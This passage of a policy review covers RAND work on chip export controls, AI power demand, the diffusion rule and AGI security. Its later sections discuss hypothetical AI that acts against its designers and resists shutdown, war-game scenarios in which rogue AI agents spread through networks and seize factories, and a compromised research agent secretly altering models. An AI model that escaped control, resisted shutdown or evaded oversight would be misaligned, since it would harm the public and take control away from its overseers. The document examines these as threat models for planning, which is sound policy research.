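Nvidia has been developing such a tool, which uses the company's own servers to measure the delays. Customers can choose whether to use it, and it will reportedly appear first on the Blackwell chips that followed the H100 and H200. A smuggler would leave it off, so it will have little effect on smuggling unless the law requires its use.

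Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* lists export certificates and periodic location checks among the features the bill could require on controlled chips. The House version would compel the commerce secretary to require location verification for exported AI chips, using techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed that version unanimously in March 2026. Avellar and Grunewald still described it as a bill in their September 2026 paper.

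Their paper also covers checks that need no change to the chips. They rate visits by inspectors as highly effective, but these are expensive and people can fake what the inspectors see. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, a server maker, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used dummy servers with the maker's labels and serial numbers to stand in for equipment already shipped illegally. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

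A cheaper idea is to pick chips at random and ask their owners to send them to a nearby American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. The short deadline makes it hard to bring a smuggled chip back from China in time. Owners would lose little, since data centers already swap out faulty chips. A study of 1,056 advanced Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center found that about 0.45% needed replacing each year. These checks would work better than paperwork, which a smuggler can forge. However, embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognize a counterfeit.

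### How much power AI would need

In its next studies on compute, RAND examined where the chips would go. In *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth*, Pilz, Mahmood and Heim (2025) calculated how much electricity AI chips would need if the rapid growth in their supply continued. They estimated that the world's AI data centers had a capacity of 11 gigawatts in 2024, and projected 68 gigawatts by 2027 and 327 gigawatts by 2030. All the world's data centers had a capacity of about 88 gigawatts in 2022. They also projected that a single training run could need one gigawatt in one place by 2028 and eight by 2030, about the output of eight nuclear reactors. A RAND newsletter about the study, reposted by Political Emails, said AI might need another 10 gigawatts in 2025, more than the total power capacity of Utah.

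TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025* repeats RAND's warning that slow permits and power shortages could push American companies to build abroad, where their chips might be less secure. RAND later studied the barriers to expanding the American grid, and its *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* argues for tackling them together instead of through isolated reforms.

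RAND's figures depend almost completely on the assumption of exponential growth, and small differences in the growth rate lead to large differences in capacity by 2030. The figures imply growth of about 76% a year. CSIS (2025) forecast that American AI data centers would grow from 4 gigawatts in 2024 to 84 in 2030, or about 66% a year. If both forecasts were right, the American share of the world's AI capacity would fall from 36% to 26%. That would be surprising, because American companies are doing most of the building, much of it in the United States. More likely, RAND's 2030 figure is too high or CSIS's is too low.

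Later forecasts also show demand for power rising, but not necessarily by as much as RAND projected. The Electric Power Research Institute now expects data centers of all kinds to use 9% to 17% of American electricity by 2030, about 60% more than it expected two years earlier, according to Marshall (2026), in *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*. The United States generates roughly 500 gigawatts on average, so this is about 45 to 85 gigawatts. Even allowing for idle capacity, most of RAND's 327 gigawatts would have to be built in other countries. The RAND study is best read as a calculation of what continued growth would require, and as a reason to doubt that growth will continue at that rate, since nobody has shown how the world would supply the power.

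### Heim's analysis of the diffusion rule

If many data centers have to go abroad, governments must decide which countries can have them. The Biden administration addressed this in its last days with the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule. Heim (2025) published an expert insights paper, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, on January 14, 2025, one day after the government released the rule. He presented the rule as an attempt to pursue three goals that seem to conflict: keep the United States and its partners in the lead, manage security risks, and let other countries benefit from AI. In his account, the rule used compute as a "strategic leverage point" to shape how AI spread around the world.

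The rule sorted countries into three tiers. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the top tier consisted of close allies and important partners in the chip industry, such as the United Kingdom, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, where companies could deploy as much computing power as they wanted. Adversaries in the bottom tier stayed effectively blocked. Most of the world fell in the middle tier, which capped the total computing power countries could import unless trusted companies hosted it in secure facilities.

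The limits were set in TPP, the same unit used in the controls on single chips. Each middle-tier country had a basic allowance of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,824 TPP each. A country could get up to twice as much under certain conditions. Companies from the top tier could apply for a special status that let them build in the middle tier without using up its allowance, but American companies with that status had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

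Heim asks in his subtitle whether export controls can create a U.S.-led AI ecosystem. The rule relied on middle-tier countries accepting its terms because they had no other supplier. *Silent Saboteurs*, from Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, infers that one aim was to tie these countries to American infrastructure and standards before China could make enough chips to offer an alternative. It questions the assumptions behind this plan. If China caught up sooner than expected, the caps would have pushed customers toward Chinese suppliers.

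Critics also disliked how the rule treated friendly countries. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) argued that most countries would have less AI computing power than a single top American company, which in effect kept them from developing state-of-the-art models. The rule's drafters intended this, as they wanted middle-tier countries to be able to develop any model "short of the frontier". The limit is a serious loss of independence for a government that hopes to have its own AI industry, and it is hard to see why India or Poland deserved it.

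However, the rule responded to a real security problem. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, American and allied firms have to expand overseas, but every new site is another place from which chips can leak. Cloud companies also choose sites for cheap power and financial incentives, not for national security. A government that drops the caps has to address these risks another way.

### From withdrawal to licensed sales

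The Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025, that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies would have had to comply with most of it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Because the caps never took effect, nobody knows whether they would have kept the world dependent on American chips or driven it toward Chinese ones. Washington has since negotiated with countries one at a time. In November 2025, it authorized exports of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Washington is still using chips as leverage, as Heim described, but the terms now depend on each deal.

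Policy on China loosened too. The government said in July 2025 that it would license the H20 again, and in December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the proceeds. A BIS rule implemented the change in January 2026. Chips above the 4,800 threshold still need a license, but BIS now reviews applications for China case by case, instead of generally refusing them, if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

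The H200 has a TPP of 15,824, more than three times that of the A100, which the United States had blocked in 2022. Blackwell chips exceed the new ceiling. The rule also limits shipments to China to half of what the seller has shipped to American customers, and requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips. The memory limit corrects the omission that had let the H20 through, although BIS set it high enough to allow the H200.

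Licenses did not immediately lead to sales. Chinese regulators had already discouraged companies from buying the H20. In February 2026 Nvidia told investors that the American government had approved small amounts of H200s for China, but that the company had not yet earned any revenue from them. By then the Chinese government was as much an obstacle to sales as the American government, which few people had expected when the controls began.

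Enforcement remains the weakest part of the system. According to Avellar and Grunewald, BIS was struggling with a relatively small budget and outdated technology as of July 2026, and they thought that even the $450 million the administration had requested for fiscal 2027 would not be enough. BIS's export rules still did not cover renting computing power online, so a company that could not buy a chip might still use one in another country. BIS also had no system for accrediting outside auditors. A manufacturer is not responsible for what happens after a distributor resells its chips, unless it knew that the reseller meant to divert them. Chipmakers therefore have limited reason to look closely at their distributors' customers, though BIS forbids them from deliberately avoiding the information.

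### The case against the controls

Opponents of the controls point first to lost sales. When the US government restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for inventory it could no longer sell, and said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of the chips that quarter. Lost sales also leave less money for research and weaken Nvidia's hold on the programmers who write software for its chips. But Nvidia's revenue rose 69% that quarter, to $44.1 billion, and while customers elsewhere are waiting for chips, the lost sales cost the company much less than these figures suggest. The argument about programmers is stronger, because Chinese developers who learn to use Huawei's chips may not return to Nvidia's.

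This is part of a broader objection that controls speed up the rival industry they are supposed to hold back. Before 2022, Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy Chinese chips, since Nvidia's were better. The controls guaranteed Huawei a market. But Beijing was supporting the industry anyway. In the RAND study *Full Stack*, Chan, Smith and colleagues (2025) describe Chinese industrial policy for every layer of AI, from chips to applications, which they expected to speed up China's progress, particularly through support for research, talent, applications and subsidized computing. That weakens the claim that the controls caused China's drive for self-sufficiency, although they almost certainly made it more urgent.

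It is also unclear how much of China's chip supply so far was made in China. Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS. If so, some of the chips that appear to be successful Chinese substitutes were made in Taiwan, and they are evidence of failed enforcement more than of strong Chinese factories. Those factories still cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines. This supports keeping the controls on chipmaking equipment, even if one thinks the limits on finished chips do more harm than good.

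DeepSeek is the best-known evidence that the controls failed. The company said it trained its model on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to be legal under the first version of the rule. Its success therefore shows what a skilled team could do with chips that got through a loophole, and is weaker evidence about the stricter rules that followed.

In a May 2025 RAND commentary, *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap—but America's Real Advantage Lies Elsewhere*, Heim argued that Chinese models would catch up in quality but that the United States would keep its advantage in total compute. Total compute determines how many people can use a model, how many AI agents can work at once and how many experiments a lab can run. Preserving this advantage is a more defensible goal for export controls than preventing China from ever building a good model, but it makes the policy harder to judge because supporters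 can no longer use a single Chinese model as a test.

Smuggling is the most practical objection. CSIS cites an estimate that more than a million deliberately downgraded Nvidia chips reached China through gray markets after October 2022. That estimate needs some care, because Nvidia designed its downgraded chips to be sold openly to China, and many of those sales were legal. The Super Micro indictment is firmer evidence that some people find large-scale smuggling worth the effort. Avellar and Grunewald reply that a check is useful if it makes evasion more expensive, even if some smugglers get past it. They are partly right, because smuggled chips are expensive and come without the maker's support, and buyers cannot count on getting another thousand. But the success of a policy to limit China's total compute depends on how many chips get through, and estimates vary widely.

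One objection to controls built into chips is that a chip that can be limited remotely is less secure. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had proposed location tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia replied that its chips had no hidden access or kill switches, and that adding them would help hackers. The concern is serious for offline licensing, because a flaw in the licensing system could let an attacker shut down hospitals, banks and data centers that had done nothing wrong. Governments would also worry that Washington might do the same in a trade dispute. Some proposals would require a majority of a group of governments to approve licenses, but none has a detailed design.

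Location checks are easier to justify. They use the chip's existing ability to prove its identity, do not need to see what the owner is computing, and cannot turn anything off. An owner still loses some privacy because the checks reveal where the chips are, but a company that has bought controlled chips under an export license has usually already told BIS their location. Lawmakers may later add powers to a system that began as a location check. Congress could reduce this risk by passing a law that limits the system to checking location, and chipmakers could publish the software that performs the check so that customers can inspect it.

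## Preparing governments for artificial general intelligence

Export controls mostly buy time, and RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence studies what the US government should do with that time. Its work starts from five national security problems that Jim Mitre and Joel Predd described in a February 2025 paper, a month before Mitre presented them to the Senate. Mitre and Predd did not predict whether or when AGI would arrive. In a RAND interview, *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), Mitre said he did not know how AI would develop over the next five years. He and Predd wrote the paper because technologists were raising alarms about national security, which was not their field, while many people in national security had not kept up with AI.

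### Are the five problems really five?

- **Wonder weapons:** The first state to reach AGI might suddenly gain a decisive weapon. Mitre's example is a cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot strike back.
- **Systemic shifts:** AGI might change what makes a country powerful, for example by helping the side that searches for hidden forces more than the side that hides them. Here the advantage goes to the country that adopts AGI best, which may not be the one that invents it.
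- **Empowered nonexperts:** AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" that explains to untrained people how to make dangerous weapons, such as virulent malware.
- **Artificial entities:** An AGI might act on its own, against its designers' intentions, and resist attempts to turn it off.
- **Instability:** The race to AGI might itself cause a war, because a government fears what its rival is about to gain.

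The list is most useful if each problem could happen without the others and needs its own remedy. This is clearly true of artificial entities, since a country with no enemies could still lose control of an AGI. It is also true of empowered nonexperts, because an AGI that always obeyed its user would solve the control problem but increase the danger from nonexperts.

Wonder weapons and systemic shifts are harder to separate, since both concern AI changing the balance of power and differ mostly in speed. A cyber capability that one country gained overnight would be a wonder weapon, but if many countries gained it over ten years, it would be part of a systemic shift. The distinction still matters for strategy. A government that expects a wonder weapon will try to be first, while one that expects a systemic shift will spend more on training and reorganizing its forces. Mitre cites historical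 research on military innovation to support the claim that adopting a technology matters more than inventing it. History gives less support to the idea of a lasting wonder weapon, since the closest precedent, the atomic bomb, gave the United States a monopoly for only four years.

Instability is the least independent of the five problems, because it comes largely from the fear that a rival will get a wonder weapon. But it is also the only one that could arise without AGI. Mitre told the senators that beliefs about AGI could become as important as the technology itself, so two governments could go to war over AGI even if neither would ever have built it.

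Mitre uses the list mainly to show that solving one problem can worsen another. A crash program like the Manhattan Project would help the United States stay ahead, but it might push China to race and make the world less stable. A moratorium would reduce the risk of a rogue AI but might let China or another country take the lead. The list is therefore useful for checking a strategy that concentrates on one danger. It is less useful to an official who has to choose, because it doesn't estimate how likely or how bad each problem is. It also includes little on mass unemployment or unrest at home, which RAND later examined at length in its games.

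RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) uses the same five problems to look for shared interests. It argues that both countries want to avoid an accidental war, and that neither can alone manage misuse by terrorists or a crisis caused by autonomous AI. Its main precedent is a modest one, the November 2024 agreement between the two countries' leaders that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

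The press paid more attention to the most dramatic item on the list. The Washington Times (2025) reported that RAND was warning lawmakers about "wonder weapons" in cyberspace. Mitre had listed these weapons as one of five possibilities, and his testimony expressed his own views, not RAND's.

### How the "Day After AGI" games work

Mitre also told the senators that the government should understand the technology better, experiment with military uses, and plan for contingencies such as a loss of control or a sudden Chinese lead. RAND's "Day After AGI" games are an attempt to start that planning. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) explains the reasoning behind them. AGI's effects could be so large, and are so uncertain, that the government probably cannot deal with them mainly through rules written in advance. It is more likely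 to make policy during crises, which it can practice for.

The format comes from an older RAND exercise, also called the Day After. A game lasts two hours, has 10 to 16 players and requires no preparation, so RAND can run the same scenario many times with different people. The players usually play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president, and the facilitator plays the national security advisor. Players represent their department's interests but do not imitate any real secretary. The game is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world that is the same as today's except where the scenario changes it.

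In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on a crisis, using intelligence reports and public information, and answers their questions. The facilitator then leads a discussion of goals and options, including some that the players' fictional staffs have prepared. By the second turn, the crisis has developed, usually for the worse. The players get another briefing, make new recommendations to the president and reconsider what they did in the first turn. Some groups also work backward to identify what could have prevented the crisis.

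A notetaker records the discussion. RAND analysts later compare the notes from several runs of a scenario and pick out the questions that players' decisions depended on, the capabilities players wished they had, and the "playbooks" someone should have written beforehand.

RAND runs these games on the Infinite Potential platform. Girven, who works on the platform, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in its first year, totaling more than 1,400 hours of play. That works out to 13 or 14 players per game. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of runs in the hundreds, with players from governments, industry, universities and partner countries.

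### Options against a rogue AI

Smith and his coauthors ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times, starting in spring 2025. It opens after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems around the world, and are taking over factories.

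The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI had escaped, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. A government that wrongly blamed China could threaten the country whose cooperation it most needed.

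The players suggested some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, including protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They doubted that the government could shut down every connected machine, and wanted to know which were the riskiest, how to get companies to turn them off, and whether the machines had manual backups. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the AI had spread as widely as in the scenario. Governments therefore have to prepare most of the useful options before a crisis.

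Much of the necessary expertise is in private companies, and the government would depend on network owners to tell it what the AI was doing. The players wanted a way to analyze an unfamiliar AI quickly, perhaps in partnership with the labs, but they were unsure what form it should take.

RAND counted 17 current or former officials among the 50 players, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In the third game, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. The results are therefore weaker evidence of how a real cabinet would behave than the role-playing suggests.

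### Unrest and economic disruption

RAND released two further reports in 2026 about domestic dangers. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, by Arnold, Doll and colleagues, covers seven games played between June 2025 and April 2026 by former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers. In the scenario, China runs an information campaign that exploits Americans' anger about jobs lost to AI and their worries about AI safety. The campaign then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure.

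The players found ordinary diplomatic, economic and cyber responses too weak or too slow. They struggled to distinguish between protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage in time to act. State and local officials might face such a campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies, and the United States had few ways to work with allies to identify who was responsible. The players also thought that hostile messages worked because the audience already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing.

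Arnold and her coauthors recommend giving the government a clearer view of frontier AI development, sharing information faster between agencies, and naming who leads when a campaign crosses state lines. They also want response options that do not mirror the attack, partnerships with AI developers before a crisis, and joint work with allies. Their most unusual recommendation is to treat public trust as a national security priority, through job retraining, AI literacy and credible safety commitments from AI firms. Retraining and safety commitments would be useful even if China never ran such a campaign. But calling trust a security matter could lead officials to treat genuine complaints about AI as foreign influence. The scenario encourages this because the unrest in it does serve a foreign power.

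*Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Sytsma and colleagues, November 2026) covers 26 games played from April 2025 to May 2026 by people from government, business and civic groups. The two scenarios were Economic Crisis and Business and Civil Society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could eliminate whole categories of jobs faster than existing support for the unemployed could handle. The paper concludes more broadly that economic and social disruption could outpace every tool the government now has, so it has to prepare in advance.

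Another RAND report, *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios*, also covers 26 games. They ran from June 2025 to February 2026 and included scenarios about European energy and the Korean Peninsula. Both reports include the Business and Civil Society scenario over overlapping periods, so adding their totals could count some games twice.

### What the games can and cannot establish

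The games are good at finding gaps in preparation. If a group with former deputy secretaries asks who has the authority to disconnect a data center and nobody knows, that question is worth answering now. The games can also show that a decision depends on a fact the government can't quickly learn, such as the source of the attack on Los Angeles.

However, the games can't show how likely a crisis is, because RAND writes the crisis into each scenario. The economic scenarios assume severe disruption from advanced AI, so the players' worry about unemployment is a reaction to the scenario and not evidence that jobs will disappear. Robot Insurgency withholds the attacker's identity in the first turn, so it is unsurprising that identifying the attacker became a main concern. The players' responses to each possible attacker are more informative, because the scenario did not dictate them.

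The games also do not test the remedies. Players can ask for more analysts, backup systems and plans without paying for them or giving anything up, but an official with a fixed budget would need to know which to buy first. One way to find out would be to give a playbook to some groups but not others and compare their decisions. The societal warfare games also relied on players in cabinet roles to judge how the public would react, and the players' view of why propaganda works needs checking against studies of real audiences.

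*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 runs of a different game, Intelligence Rising, over four years. It also reports that AI races destabilize the simulated world, that international cooperation is crucial, and that companies' interests are hard to align with national ones. Agreement between separately designed games makes it less likely that one set of facilitators produced the result. The agreement is still weak evidence about real governments, because people who design and play AI games probably share many ideas about what an AI race looks like.

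RAND plans to look for trends once it has run individual scenarios enough times. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found that players who believed in a strong first-mover advantage favored more aggressive responses. This result already deserves a proper test, because players were not randomly assigned their beliefs and more hawkish people may have been more inclined to believe in the advantage.

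### AGI Rideout against "winner takes all"

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that an all-out race for AGI, based on the belief that the first country to get it wins for good, is itself a serious danger to the United States. Much of the debate about AGI assumes that the leader's AI would quickly build better AI and no rival could catch up. If that is true, almost any risk taken to finish first might be worth it. Frelinger and Mueller want the country to put avoiding disaster on the way to AGI first, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

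Their case has several premises, and a reader could accept some without the others. One is that the transition will be long and uneven. Frelinger said in a RAND podcast (2026) that AI and its applications will develop at different speeds in different fields, so the period before a world with AGI may last much longer than some people imagine. A country could then lead in software but lag in weapons. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) makes the related argument that a resilient country could overtake the first mover even if it adopts AI later.

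For a believer in winner-takes-all, this is the best premise to dispute. Mueller's broad definition of AGI includes AI that can do much of its own improvement with little human involvement, which is the mechanism the winner-takes-all view relies on. If such a system could also speed up robotics, weapons design and manufacturing, the uneven period might be short. Factories, testing and military training take time, which favors Frelinger and Mueller, but nobody has seen such a system.

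A second premise is that governments have little control over the pace or direction of AI. Frelinger and Mueller compare the race to shooting rapids on an unmapped river, where staying upright matters more than speed. This view counts against both a moratorium and a crash program. It is also somewhat at odds with the case for chip controls, which assumes that governments can at least affect how fast a rival moves. The two positions are consistent only if the controls have a modest effect.

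Frelinger and Mueller also argue that the belief in a permanent winner is dangerous whether or not it is true. Governments act on guesses about the future, and a leader who thinks a rival is about to win forever has a reason to take desperate risks. The results of the Two Moonshots games support this. The CSIS trial of a nuclear crisis points the other way, but its players faced a much less frightening prospect than a rival months away from permanent dominance.

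The last premise, which gives the strategy its name, is that resilience buys time. In the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union each feared that a surprise attack would destroy its nuclear forces. By the late 1960s each side had weapons that could survive such an attack, so leaders in a crisis no longer had to act at once. Frelinger and Mueller want similar breathing room for AI. They recommend making the AI ecosystem harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. Either would make it less alarming to fall behind for a while.

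The nuclear analogy is the weakest part of the argument. A submarine carrying nuclear missiles could threaten unbearable retaliation even if the enemy had more and better weapons. AI has no known equivalent, and a well-protected data center would not save a country from a rival with far better AI. The superpowers also reached their safer position through a large and expensive arms buildup. If the winner-takes-all view is right about the size of the lead, surviving the transition might only delay defeat.

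Still, Rideout does not require certainty that this view is wrong. Many of its measures, such as protecting data centers and preparing defenses against AI-enabled weapons, would also help a country that was racing. The strategies conflict when a move could bring a lead but risks a war. Someone who thinks a lasting victory is unlikely should reject such moves much more often.

### Deterrence by threatening to sabotage AI

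Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different answer to the same fear in their 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy". Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argued that no major power would let a rival build it unopposed, and that states would threaten to sabotage projects they saw as a danger to their survival. Sabotage could range from covert interference with training to physical attacks on data centers. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and thought it could keep the peace if governments managed it carefully.

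Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, were unconvinced. One of the three summarizes their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*:

- The threat is not credible, since neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.
- Intelligence about a rival's progress would be too unreliable to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack.
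- The threat probably would not deter, because a country that reached superintelligence before the attack could then prevent it.
- The doctrine would be profoundly destabilizing.

The objection about thresholds is especially strong. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd call the threshold to AGI "unknown, potentially unknowable", and a government can't clearly warn a rival against crossing a threshold that neither can identify. Outside critics have made similar points. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than the strategy's proponents admit, and Wildeford is also skeptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

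The objection about credibility is weaker. It applies to bombing hundreds of sites but less to a cyberattack that quietly ruins a training run, which MAIM also includes. A threat that lacks credibility can still be destabilizing, because it may lead a rival to prepare for an attack even if it is too weak to stop the rival's project. Geist and Lohn made a similar argument in 2018, that a system for tracking missiles could be dangerous without working well.

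Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They predict that states will want to sabotage a rival's project whatever doctrine anyone adopts, and they think the right measures can turn this impulse into stable deterrence. If the prediction is right, the temptation will remain even if the doctrine works badly, so the critics at RAND need another way to reduce it. Rideout is an attempt at one. The two approaches conflict in practice, because deterrence by sabotage works only if AI projects stay vulnerable, while Rideout is meant to make them resilient.

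RAND researchers do not all model the problem the same way. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, used game theory and found that mutual sabotage was the dominant equilibrium, the outcome that self-interested players tend toward. This supports the prediction that states will be tempted to sabotage each other, but not the hope for peace, because successful deterrence would prevent the sabotage. When Root added risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control, cooperation became possible.

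RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* presents another model, this one of when two rival states could agree to restrain themselves. Each state first decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry. Then, in every period until AGI arrives, each chooses to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. A state that cannot see what its own companies are doing cannot prove to a rival that it is complying, so the report treats registries of computing power, licensing and audits as part of national security. Fear of a catastrophe deters some cheating, but a state that cheats to reach AGI first will stop only if it expects to be caught.

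Restraint also gets harder to enforce as AGI approaches. If cheating immediately gains a state three units of advantage but then loses it one unit a year in cooperation, the state ends up worse off if it cheats ten years before AGI, but better off if it cheats two years before. Based on its model, RAND recommends building verification early, helping a rival build its own oversight, and inventing ways to tie each state's position after AGI to how it behaved before. The last idea is the most important for the final years before AGI, but also the least developed.

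These disagreements extend beyond sabotage. Chorev and Predd urged the United States to assume the worst about AI when planning for a crisis, but Frelinger and Mueller warn that assuming there will be a permanent winner can itself cause a crisis. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) try to turn such polarized arguments into concrete strategies. They look for a security order stable enough to let rivals keep competing, an approach closer to Rideout than to an all-out race.

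### Could AI cause human extinction?

Michael Vermeer, who also worked on the Robot Insurgency games, led a 2025 RAND study of whether AI could wipe out humanity through nuclear war, engineered pandemics or climate change. His team found this possible but extremely difficult. Vermeer wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war worry him more than AI doom. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reported that the team considered pandemics a more plausible route to extinction than nuclear war or climate change.

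Human extinction would be difficult to cause because there are so many people and they live in so many places. A disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would still leave 800,000. Vermeer's team concluded that an AI could succeed only if it aimed to cause extinction, controlled the physical systems involved, got people to help it or at least not notice, and kept running without people to maintain it.

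This is a useful correction to arguments that go straight from superintelligence to extinction. But extinction is an extreme outcome, and an AI could kill a tenth of humanity without causing it. The team could also only examine methods that people can already describe, and a much more capable AI might find others. Vermeer does not think the result justifies ignoring the risk. He opposes shutting down AI research but supports stronger safety measures and planning.

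A writer at Talking Points Memo did not understand many of the assumptions in a RAND report on existential risk, but he called its recommendations sensible. He did not name the report. He particularly agreed that developers should show AI is safe before releasing it widely and that publicly accountable institutions should share in the decisions.

### AI that improves itself

Whether AI can speed up its own development affects several of these arguments, including those about how fast a leader could pull away. In October 2026, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*. AI systems already do a significant part of AI research, and several frontier labs report that AI writes most of their new code. But no system that a lab has disclosed sets its own research agenda or designs its successors.

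Nobody outside the labs knows how much this speeds up progress. Writing more code does not necessarily produce better models if the slow step is choosing experiments or waiting for computing power. Sarma and colleagues say that no one systematically reports the share of research that AI does, the computing power used for experiments that AI directs, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI-generated ideas. These figures would help show whether a self-reinforcing process has begun. Until labs report them, both the fast and slow scenarios remain possible.

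Sarma and his coauthors classify the ways AI can contribute to its own improvement, and propose policies meant to work tolerably well however AI develops. That is sensible when the growth rate is unknown. The proposals also do not depend on resolving Frelinger and Mueller's disagreement with people who expect a permanent winner.

RAND researchers identify one problem that does not depend on the speed of AI progress. An AI agent that does research inside a lab can reach its most sensitive code, data and models, much like a trusted employee. RAND's security levels already plan for dishonest employees. But an attacker who compromised a research agent could steal from the lab and also subtly alter the models that the agent helps to build, and those models might later help to build others.

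## RAND staff and the 2023 executive order on AI

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies instructions on AI, including one for the Commerce Department to make companies report on their most powerful models. RAND researchers had helped the White House with the text. Within a year, Senator Ted Cruz accused RAND of playing an "outsized role" in drafting the order and of having close ties to companies that would benefit from it.

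### Two Senate testimonies

Matheny testified before the Senate's homeland security committee on March 8, 2023, eight months after he became RAND's president. In his written statement, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023), he explained why security agencies find AI hard to deal with. Private companies drive it, it changes faster than policy, and most people who can assess it have never worked on national security. It is also hard to tell who misused a system or whether they meant to. He suggested eight actions, several of them modest, such as short federal appointments for private-sector experts. The boldest were to consider a regulatory framework for AI and to consider tracking where high-performance computing hardware goes and what people use it for.

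Alstott, the founding director of TASP, testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security Committee on September 19. According to the committee's hearing record, *Advanced Technology* (2023), Senator Maggie Hassan introduced him as a RAND scientist and "an expert for the National Science Foundation", which suggests he still had a formal tie to the government. The other witnesses came from CSIS and from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Matheny had founded. Hassan, a Democrat, and Mitt Romney, the senior Republican present, both said they were more worried about AI's dangers than hopeful about its benefits.

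Alstott told senators that existing models were "already capable of assisting nonstate actors with biological attacks". This would probably have given them a stronger impression of the risk than RAND's own red-team study supported when Mouton and colleagues published it four months later.

Alstott's *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023) ends with six recommendations that are much more specific than Matheny's. One would apply security rules to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. He described such a model as several times larger than any previous AI system. The executive order, issued six weeks later, used the same number.

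### What companies had to report

The dispute centers on section 4, especially section 4.2, in which Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from anyone developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", a large general-purpose model that performs very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that threaten security or public health. The order's examples are helping nonexperts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards.

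Developers had to tell the government about:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done to make the model safer.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, was to write guidance for the tests. Until it did, developers had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Section 4.2 gave the government no power to stop a company from training or releasing a model.

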